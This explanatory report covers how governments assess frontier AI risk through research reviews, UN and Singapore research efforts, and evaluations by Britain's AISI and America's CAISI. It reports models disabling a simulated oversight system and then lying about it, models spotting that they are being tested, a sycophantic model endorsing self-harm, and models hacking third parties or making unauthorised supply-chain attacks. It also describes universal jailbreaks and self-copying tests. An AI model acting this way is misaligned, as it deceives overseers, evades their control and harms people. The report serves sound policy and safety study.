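# How governments assess whether AI risks have been adequately studied

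## What governments have to judge, and who judges it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and operating a computer. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build frontier models, and governments have to decide what, if anything, to require of the companies. That decision depends partly on evidence about risk. Much of the evidence is new or incomplete, and the companies hold a good deal of it, so a government has to assess the evidence before it can assess the risk.

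Ministers and legislators have to judge whether they know enough about a danger to require something of developers, or enough to leave them alone. Leaving them alone is also a decision that needs evidence.

On a Saturday in December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, asked AI developers to open their models to independent testers before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. But the next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would require such testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) explains that the leading developers are American and Chinese, and that if Britain passed such a law alone, it could lose access to their models, including the ones it needs for its own defence. Reynolds did not dispute the danger,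 but he objected that a British testing law would do little to reduce it and might do some harm.

### Three judgements

Whether a risk has been studied enough depends on three questions that people often confuse: whether anyone understands the hazard, whether anyone can measure it, and whether anyone outside the company that developed the AI can measure it. The answers can differ widely, as they do for the risk that AI will help someone carry out a cyberattack.

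Security researchers understand this hazard fairly well. Attackers look for a target, find a flaw in its software, write code that exploits the flaw, and stay inside long enough to steal or destroy something. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found that AI helps at several of these stages, most clearly in finding flaws and writing malicious code. In the final of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion.

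Bengio and colleagues could not establish how much worse AI has made cybersecurity overall. The number of recorded attacks rose, but better detection would also raise it, and defenders can use the same tools to find and patch flaws first. Their evidence stops in December 2025, when nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack by itself in the real world. By August 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) could cite disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI tools had enabled an attack on the UK's benefits system.

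Measuring the hazard is harder. Testers usually do it with an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what safeguards can stop it from doing. They start from a threat, such as a criminal group breaking into a company's network, and choose tasks that represent parts of it. They give the model the tools an attacker would have, run it on the tasks, usually many times, and compare the results with correct answers, the performance of human experts, or a level set beforehand. A benchmark is a standard set of such tasks, which lets testers compare models. In red-teaming, a team plays the adversary and adapts its attacks to the model. This can find failures a fixed test would miss, though another team may not be able to reproduce them.

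Test results can misrepresent what an AI system could do in a real cyberattack. Most of the cyber evaluations that Bengio and colleagues reviewed tested single skills, not a full attack from start to finish. Models that do well when they can read the target's source code do not reliably do well when they cannot. In 2025 one AI system placed in the top 3% at a hacking contest for high-school students but solved nothing at a professional one. Models have improved a great deal since, so the scores themselves no longer matter much, but the assessment of the system clearly depended on which test was used. A score can be too high if the test questions were in the training data, or too low if the testers did not draw out the model's full ability. Outsiders who built better software around some models reportedly got more hacking skill out of them than pre-release tests had found.

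People outside the company need access, skill and money to do the measuring. Developers know what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how the model scored on internal tests, and they keep much of this private. They also have internal models stronger than anything the public can use. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from a Washington national-security think tank, describes technical expertise as concentrated in a handful of companies while the federal government is "playing catch-up". On money, Metreweli compared the £80m a year for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the more than £2tn spent on AI worldwide each year, a ratio of about 0.004%. This is limited evidence of a funding shortage, since much of the £2tn pays for chips and data centres, and testing a model costs far less than building one. Access is probably a greater constraint than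 money, because AISI can test a model before release only with the developer's permission.

For help with a cyberattack, the three answers are roughly yes, partly, and only if the developer agrees. The answers differ for other hazards. For biological weapons, treaties and secrecy laws impede direct experiments, and researchers often measure how much a model helps with harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. For loss of control (AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it), much of the evidence is still theory, modelling and laboratory work, so even the first judgement remains open. A government that asks for tests in all three areas will get results that differ greatly in value.

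### Why a capability is not yet a risk

A model's capability to help with an attack leads to harm only if somebody wants to attack, there is an opportunity such as an unpatched system, and the safeguards fail, which may be the model's refusals, the developer's monitoring or the target's own defences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) suggests treating the model's safeguards as a multiplier equal to the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the capability. If that probability is zero, misuse of the model causes no harm, however capable the model is.

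For example, suppose 100 groups attempt a break-in each year and 10 succeed with the tools they already have. A new model would double their success rate, and this improvement over their existing tools is called the model's uplift. If all 100 groups use the model, 20 succeed, so it accounts for 10 extra break-ins. If safeguards keep 90 of the groups from using it, the expected number of extra break-ins falls to one. The model's evaluation score is the same in both cases. Now suppose the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. Users can then remove the safeguards, so the expected number of extra break-ins rises back towards 10, and nobody can recall the model.

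*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that the design of an evaluation should start from the attacker's baseline skills, the infrastructure they can use, and the governance regime around them. Otherwise, two laboratories may appear to measure the same risk when, for example, one assumes the attacker is a novice and the other assumes a state agency.

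Governments still have reason for concern. Testers can measure capabilities before release, but attackers and their opportunities mostly become known afterwards, so a strong result on a capability test may be the only early warning a government gets. And in the hacks during testing that Taylor lists, the AI system did the hacking itself, so one of the conditions, a malicious user, was not needed.

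### The evidence dilemma and the evaluation gap

The evidence dilemma is that governments risk making bad rules if they act before the evidence is complete, and risk harm if they wait. For example, some governments set their requirements by the computing power used to train a model. Developers then found that they could also improve results by applying more computing power each time someone uses the model, and a threshold on training alone may miss that gain. CNAS points out that waiting is also risky, because safeguards take time to develop and a government that starts only when the threat arrives will be late. It adds that one catastrophe could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. CNAS favours fast American progress in AI and warns against onerous regulation, but it still concedes that most early rules will have to rest on projections.

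But waiting does not by itself produce evidence. If only the developer can run the tests, and nobody has to report incidents, a government may know little more in two years than it knows today. That suggests a middle course of requiring information first and deciding on restrictions later. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the European Union and the United States have all started on such measures, including safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting. If the fear proves groundless, such a rule will have been less of a burden than a ban. Reynolds's objection still applies, since a testing requirement could also lead a company to withhold a model from a country.

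The evaluation gap is the difference between what tests before release show and how a model performs or behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues trace it to several causes. Many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. For example, a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Scores are also poor predictors of behaviour in use. In one study, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot foresee every use, and researchers got past safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. During 2025 it also became more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous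 capability could go undetected.

A high score can therefore overstate how useful a model is at real work, and a model that passes its tests can still be dangerous. Ministers should worry more about the second error. Finding no serious flaw does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the testers had little time or limited access. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that better evaluations would lead to faster and more confident policy decisions. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where the dispute is partly about facts that a better test could settle. Better evaluations would help less where people agree on the facts but disagree about how much risk to accept.

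### Who makes the judgements

How much risk to accept is a political question. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of British MPs, wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that such decisions must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. In practice, developers have made many of these decisions, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

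Ministers propose rules, set budgets and negotiate with other countries. Legislatures pass the rules and hold inquiries. Security agencies contribute what they know about attackers, much of it secret. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, opened a centre on AI threats in October 2026. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold of cyber capability to define the models it covers, so outsiders cannot check what the threshold is. Government AI institutes test models and study how to test them. The best known are AISI and its American counterpart CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, called CAISI until autumn 2026. Standards bodies, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, set out how to run a test or manage a risk, so that results from different places can be compared. Public auditors, such as Britain's National Audit Office and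 the US Government Accountability Office, examine whether departments have the staff, money and plans to do the work.

Few of these bodies can make a developer do anything. Regulators can demand information, order changes and penalise a refusal, while research bodies can only investigate and advise. AISI is a research body, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, that it will hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the company's. The European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, is a regulator. Keeping the two roles separate has an advantage, because a company may show more to a body that cannot punish it, and AISI has worked on those terms so far. The disadvantage is that when AISI and a company disagree, the company decides what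 to do.

### From Bletchley to the end of 2026

Most of these arrangements are about three years old. In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit and mandated the International AI Safety Report. Britain and the United States founded the first AI safety institutes the same year. Summits in Seoul and Paris followed. By the Paris meeting, in February 2025, the American position had shifted, and Vice President JD Vance warned there that too restrictive an approach would paralyse a promising technology. Both countries dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names that year. Other governments still set up similar bodies, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* counts 11 jurisdictions with them. These bodies relied largely on developers' consent, as did the safety frameworks that 12 companies published or updated in 2025.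 In these frameworks, a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches set levels.

Binding rules have followed unevenly. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025 (Ziosi et al., *Trust but Verify*, 2026). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also describes laws in New York and Illinois, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In Europe, the Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act date from 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the report of the same name. The US federal government relied at first on voluntary testing agreements with five developers, and the executive order of June 2026 also set up a voluntary framework. A House bill from the same month would make frontier developers report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers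 to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A bipartisan draft bill would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating model development for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Britain still has no frontier AI law. In November 2026 the Commons committee listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models or to halt a deployment. The government hopes instead for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027.

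Governments use six kinds of evidence to make these judgements: reviews of published research, tests that government institutes run on models, controlled trials with people, incidents involving systems in use, documents that developers disclose, and inquiries into whether public bodies have the capacity to do the work.

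## Reviews and counts of the published research

In a research review, reviewers gather the existing studies on a question, judge their quality, and state what they support together. Governments rely on reviews because officials cannot read thousands of papers and any single study may be wrong. In 2026, three international groups assessed the research on AI risk and produced a general review, a list of research still needed, and the first report of a new United Nations panel.

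### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, published an interim version. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026.

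More than 30 people write the text under Bengio's direction. They send early drafts to outside specialists, then a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of this panel. Australia chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency. More than 100 experts contributed in all. The writers decide which comments to accept and Bengio makes the final decision, so a government that objects to a passage cannot remove it.

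This arrangement warrants some caution. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, is not among the 29 countries, although some of the writers work at American universities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed a draft that assesses their products. AISI, a government body, supplies part of the secretariat. None of this shows that anyone distorted a finding, and without the companies' comments the text would probably contain more technical mistakes.

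The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, probably because the governments that nominated experts for it include China, India and the EU, which disagree about regulation and were unlikely to back a shared set of proposals, though they can agree on a description of the evidence. A minister who wants to know whether the evidence justifies a particular rule will therefore not find the answer in the report.

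The writers also have to decide which studies to trust. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, points out that the first edition did not require its sources to have passed peer review. The writers instead judged each source on its originality, its impact, and how open it was about its methods and limitations. A strict peer-review rule would have excluded many company reports, which contain evidence that nobody else has. But readers have to trust the writers' judgement more than they would in a field with a fixed grading system, such as public health.

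### How strong the evidence is for each risk

Bengio and colleagues cover eight risks, and for most of them one part of the evidence is much stronger than the rest. For AI-generated fakes, the evidence clearly shows that the harm happens but not how often. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. In an experiment with cloned voices, listeners mistook the clone for the real speaker 80% of the time. Most other evidence on frequency comes from databases of reported cases, which miss an unknown number because victims of fraud and abuse often keep quiet out of embarrassment.

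Research on manipulation, by contrast, has good experiments but little evidence from ordinary life. In one experiment with 1,242 people, talking to an AI system moved participants' beliefs about trivia answers by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking to another person. In another, with 8,221 people, AI-written propaganda moved opinions by 21.2 points and real covert propaganda moved them by 23. Yet only about 1% of the content that people flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. This may be because participants in an experiment are shown the message, while a propagandist has to find an audience, which often costs more than writing the message. People outside the laboratory also hear competing views and have more to lose by changing their minds.

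For biological weapons, the strong evidence is about what models know. One model outscored 94% of the experts who took the same test on troubleshooting virology experiments. It is far less certain how much such knowledge would help a novice, who would still need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. Bengio and colleagues also found that researchers had studied chemical weapons less than biological ones.

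The evidence on jobs comes from measured outcomes, but the results are mixed. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or assist with some of their tasks. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between exposure or adoption and overall employment. Other studies found that in the most exposed occupations, employment fell among young workers but held steady or grew among older workers. Part of the problem is that exposure is a proxy for use. Few countries collect data on which occupations use AI, so a study can classify a job as highly exposed even if the employer does not use it.

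Studies of AI's effects on mental health and personal autonomy are mostly small, short or recent. In one, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI support after working with it for three months. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 490,000 people. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused the crises, since people who are already unwell may use it more. Bengio and colleagues found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental illness.

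Experts disagree most about loss of control, which some think is implausible and others think could end in human extinction. In experiments, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not cause a loss of control, because they failed at long tasks and could not reliably copy themselves to new computers. The researchers could not say whether the behaviour seen in experiments would become more dangerous as models improve. A government would most like an answer to that question, but more examples from today's models will only partly provide one.

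The evaluation gap affects several of these risks. AI models had passed medical exams, yet in one study they gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Deepfake detectors did about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on standard test sets. In a 2025 study, experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down by 19%. Newer models would probably do better in all three cases. Still, a review cannot close the gap by collecting more studies, because averaging their results does not remove a flaw that their tests share.

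### What still needs research

In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on which safety research matters most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the result, a plan for future work. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and people from the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes. They started from the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas, and revised the text over several rounds of comments. The plan groups priorities by subject and identifies the most urgent, but it does not rank them all, and it leaves out research on AI policy.

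The priorities for risk assessment are tasks that researchers cannot yet do well. Casper and Mindermann call the evaluation of AI systems an immature field. One problem is that the worst behaviour testers find shows only that a model can be at least that bad. In a recent competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products, and nobody knows how many they missed. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch that a version of its GPT-4o model was so eager to agree with users that it endorsed unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Testers can get closer to the worst case by removing the safeguards, giving the model tools, or making small changes to its parameters, but none of these methods can establish it with high confidence.

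Assessing a model is harder when it recognises that it is being tested. When Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Casper and Mindermann therefore want tests with fewer clues that the model is being tested, and closer monitoring of models during testing. They think better tests of dangerous capabilities may be critical within several months, which is a very short time for a research programme.

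They describe the effects of AI on society as "greatly under-emphasized" in current research. These effects are difficult to study because they are spread across many people and depend on how AI is used, but some useful evidence is quite easy to collect. On a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before the mainstream press reported on it, so a government that had monitored such forums could have started asking questions that much earlier.

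Researchers also know little about how well AI companies are organised for safety. If an engineer notices alarming behaviour in a model, the danger depends partly on whether managers act on the warning or play it down. The aviation and nuclear industries have long examined how their organisations handle safety, but few people audit AI companies in the same way or use those industries' formal methods for analysing possible accidents before they happen.

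Casper and Mindermann concede that research on loss of control is closer to prediction than to empirical science. They suggest separately measuring the component abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown under given conditions. This makes the subject more concrete, but a system that has one of these abilities may be far from having all of them. They also want secure arrangements for outside testing, ideally ones that prevent the tester from copying the model's parameters and the developer from seeing the questions. Researchers know this is possible, and the remaining work is mostly engineering, along with deciding how much access each kind of test needs.

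A lack of science does not explain every gap on the list. Methods for preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material are fairly mature, but not all developers have adopted them. Casper and Mindermann add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. Where companies do not use an existing method, a rule or an incentive would do more than another study.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, in a resolution adopted by consensus, according to the United Nations. Its 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance* reports more than 2,600 applications. The panel is to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI every year and record where scientists agree and disagree,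 but it may not prescribe policy. The resolution also limits it to non-military matters, so it cannot assess autonomous weapons or an army's use of AI to develop biological weapons.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) found that governments mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Public assurance of safety therefore depends largely on the companies' goodwill, whereas makers of medicines and aircraft face independent assessment. The report also warned that tests are becoming less useful. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95%. Once several models score near the maximum, the test can no longer show which is the most capable.

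António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the work by saying "the science is here" (UN News, *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*, 2026). The panel was more guarded and listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. One is whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies. Another, of more direct concern to legislators, is whether the rules that governments and companies have adopted so far work. The panel inventoried these rules but found little evidence about their effects.

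It also found that most research on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking settings. This matters for safety because models give unsafe answers more often in languages that are rare in their training data. A safeguard designed around American bank transfers could also miss a fraud in East Africa that uses a local language and a mobile payment service. A government in that region would therefore overestimate how much evidence applies to it if it relied on the number of published studies.

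Agreement among the three groups counts for less than it seems to, because they overlap. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa of the Philippines, and sat on the steering committee in Singapore. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report. The UN panel cites the report, and the Singapore participants started from it. The overlap is understandable, since the field is young and few people have the right experience. The agreement is still worth something, because each group had dozens of other contributors who could object.

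### Counting papers, money and opinions

Counting papers seems to be a quicker way to judge whether a subject has had enough attention, but the result depends heavily on which papers are included. A government might conclude that AI risks are under-studied if only a small share of AI papers dealt with safety. Suppose researchers publish 10,000 AI papers in a year, of which 200 are about dangerous capabilities or loss of control, another 300 are about making AI more reliable, and another 500 are about bias, privacy or copyright. Safety research then makes up 2% of the total if only the first group counts as safety, 5% if the second does too, and 10% if all three do.

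The numbers in this example are invented, but researchers do disagree about what counts as safety research. Bengio and colleagues included bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects in 2025 and dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Counting papers by the scope of each edition would show a fall in safety research even if no researcher had changed subject. Casper and Mindermann define safety research as work that makes AI more trustworthy and not merely more powerful. This definition is sensible, but work on reliability often makes AI both more trustworthy and more powerful, and they say that unreliable AI agents are holding back sales.

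The total number of papers is a poor measure of knowledge. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. Bommasani observes that despite this volume, researchers still had very little information on what people use the main AI models for. The companies hold that information, so more papers by outsiders will not produce it.

Funding is just as difficult to count. Casper and Mindermann say that investment in AI capabilities continues to outpace safety work, and that total AI investment in 2026 was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 economy. They give no total for safety, so we can't calculate a ratio, though there is little doubt that safety work receives less. Even a precise ratio would be hard to interpret, because much safety work takes place inside companies that need not report it separately.

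Narrower counts can be more informative. One group of researchers surveyed 375 AI tools for biology and found that only 3% had any safeguards. Another group judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of all the top tools. These figures also depend on definitions, but they cover a fixed set of products and identify a problem that a government could act on.

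Expert surveys have a different weakness in that the experts can be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI would do on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. For the undergraduate-level problems, they gave a 50% chance that AI would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The UN panel reported a top score of 88% in 2026 on a set that also includes harder problems, so AI passed the experts' 2030 figure about four years early.

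The answer can also depend on who is asked. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would speed up enough for six years' worth to take only two. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, while superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. When the superforecasters assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long projects, their estimate rose to 18%. This suggests that the two groups disagree more about whether AI will become that capable than about what would follow. Reporting only an average of the two groups would have hidden this.

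### Where reviews fall short

Reviews are already out of date when they appear. Bengio and colleagues stopped collecting evidence before December 2025 and published two months later. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were describing models whose hacking skills had raised the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Bengio and colleagues call existing reviews, including their own, "static snapshots". They respond by listing the evidence gaps for each risk and describing four possible paths for AI up to 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration, so that a government can plan for more than one. The UN panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel also intends to publish short briefs between its annual reports, including ones on child safety and on whether AI rules work. These briefs will shorten the delay,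 but they still depend on research being done first.

Reviewers also depend on what others publish, and developers and security agencies keep much of what they know private. In biology and chemistry, researchers sometimes withhold results because the details could help someone build a weapon, so reviewers may know least about the most dangerous findings. Some of the figures they do have, such as the estimate of how many ChatGPT users are in crisis, come from the company whose product is being assessed.

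A text that many people have agreed on can also hide how much they disagree. Members of the UN panel affirm only broad agreement and don't have to endorse every point. Wording about biological weapons can vary widely between publications. In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann wrote that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years", while the UN panel wrote that the extent of the risk was poorly understood. Both statements can be true, because an attack may be possible while nobody knows how likely it is. But a minister's sense of urgency could depend heavily on which one they read.

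Bommasani argues that this problem needs a separate remedy. A review such as the International AI Safety Report summarises evidence and notes where scientists already agree, but it does not bring them together to settle what they dispute. He proposes that NeurIPS do this, because it attracts more AI researchers than any other meeting and has a strong reputation. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. Governments and organisations nominate IPCC authors, who meet repeatedly and try to reach agreement by debate rather than by vote. When they cannot agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and they can set out rival interpretations and record individual dissent.

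The most obvious objections are that AI researchers disagree too much and that a conference should not involve itself in policy. Bommasani replies to the first that the aim is to find out where researchers agree, and that an honest record of disagreement is also useful. Conflicts of interest may be a more serious obstacle, because AI companies help fund NeurIPS and some of its leaders come from industry. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these conflicts with rules like those it already uses for reviewing papers, but the pressure would be greater if a finding could lead to regulation.

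Speed is another difficulty. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years. Bengio and colleagues found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling about every seven months. If that continued for five years, roughly the time between two IPCC reports, the length would grow almost 400-fold. AI researchers could borrow the IPCC's probability scales and its practice of recording dissent without adopting its timetable. Before the UN formed its panel, Bommasani doubted that it would survive American opposition. It has so far, and its mandate to record disagreements covers part of what he wanted.

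## Tests that government institutes run on models

Government institutes also run their own tests, sometimes on models that the public cannot use yet. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out.

### The steps of an evaluation

An institute first needs access to the model. For models with private parameters, AISI has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The developer lets testers send tasks to the model, sometimes before release, and may let them turn off filters that protect the public version. Testers don't need permission to test an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that America's CAISI (now CAISSI) tested in April 2026.

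The testers then choose a threat and work out which skills it requires. For example, an AI system that copied itself across the internet would have to obtain its own parameters, get hold of computing power, install itself there and keep running. AISI wrote 20 simplified tasks that cover these stages.

Tasks range from written questions to simulated break-ins. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must exploit a weakness in a small computer system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a whole simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI does not publish the details of its most dangerous tasks.

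Testers next try to get the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They surround the model with software, called a scaffold, that lets it run programs, use other tools and break a long job into parts. After two weeks of work on one scaffold, AISI raised a leading model's success rate on cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Testers also decide how much computing power the model may use on each attempt, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text it reads and writes.

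To score the model, AISI usually runs each task ten times and compares the average with a baseline. In biology and chemistry, the baseline is the score of people with PhDs or similar experience on the same questions. In cybersecurity, it is often the time an expert needs to finish the task. AISI has timed experts on over a third of its shorter tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Earlier models are another baseline. A government may keep the level that matters to it secret, as with the cyber threshold in Executive Order 14409.

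A red team separately tests the model's safeguards by trying to get answers that the developer's policies forbid. AISI records how long the team needs, because almost any safeguard will eventually fail and the effort required shows how many people could get past it.

Finally, the institute reports flaws to the developer so that it can fix them, and tells officials what the model can do. Until the end of 2025, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* does not name the models. In 2026, AISI published several results from cyber tests of named models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre uses AISI's work when it advises businesses.

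### What AISI has found

The table shows some of the main results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025. AISI gives the biology results relative to the experts, so the absolute scores in those rows are approximate.

| Task | Attempts per task | Baseline | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 280 open-ended biology questions | 10 | Experts: 38% | About 61% |
| Questions on fixing failed biology experiments | 10 | Experts: 44% | About 83% |
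| Similar laboratory questions with images, in three sets | 20 | Experts: 42%, 48% and 64% | Above the experts from mid-2025 |
| Cyber tasks for someone early in a security career | 10 | Models of late 2023: under 9% | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | 10 | Models of late 2023: under 5% | Over 40% |
| 11 simplified self-copying tasks | 10 | Best model of early 2023: under 5% | Over 60% |

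The biology scores are the most striking, but they mostly measure knowledge and advice. When AISI asked models to complete a longer biological design task on a computer, they could find the parts but often failed to put them together correctly. The self-copying tests showed a similar pattern, with models doing best at getting money and computing power and worse at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully outside the laboratory.

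In its safeguard tests, AISI found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of malicious request, for every system it tested. Its specialists needed 10 minutes and a publicly known trick to get one model to help with biological misuse. With a model released six months later, they needed over seven hours and had to invent a new method. That is real progress, though it comes from two models in the area that developers defend most heavily. Across models, AISI found almost no link between general ability and resistance to attack. Safeguards seem to improve when a company works on them, so a government cannot assume that the next model will be safer because it is more capable.

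Cyber results rose fastest in 2026. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the new Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

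AISI then received a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had not finished. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. A government that relies on a test of Claude Mythos Preview therefore needs to know which version AISI tested, because versions with the same name had different results.

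These ranges have no active defenders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Institutes also test how models behave when nobody has asked them to cause harm. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that other people will use.

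### What CAISI has found

CAISI's public evaluations have focused on Chinese models and how far they trail American ones. In 2025, CAISI found that several DeepSeek models were behind leading American models in performance, cost and security. That November, it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time, though still behind the leading American models.

In May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that compared it with American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. On a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, DeepSeek scored an estimated 32%, based on a subset of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 scored 71% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46%. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44%, GPT-5.5 78% and Opus 60%. The scores were much closer on a set of graduate-level science questions, where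 DeepSeek scored 90%, GPT-5.5 96% and Opus 91%.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the full set of results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of success. DeepSeek scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task where DeepSeek had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would have about 93%.

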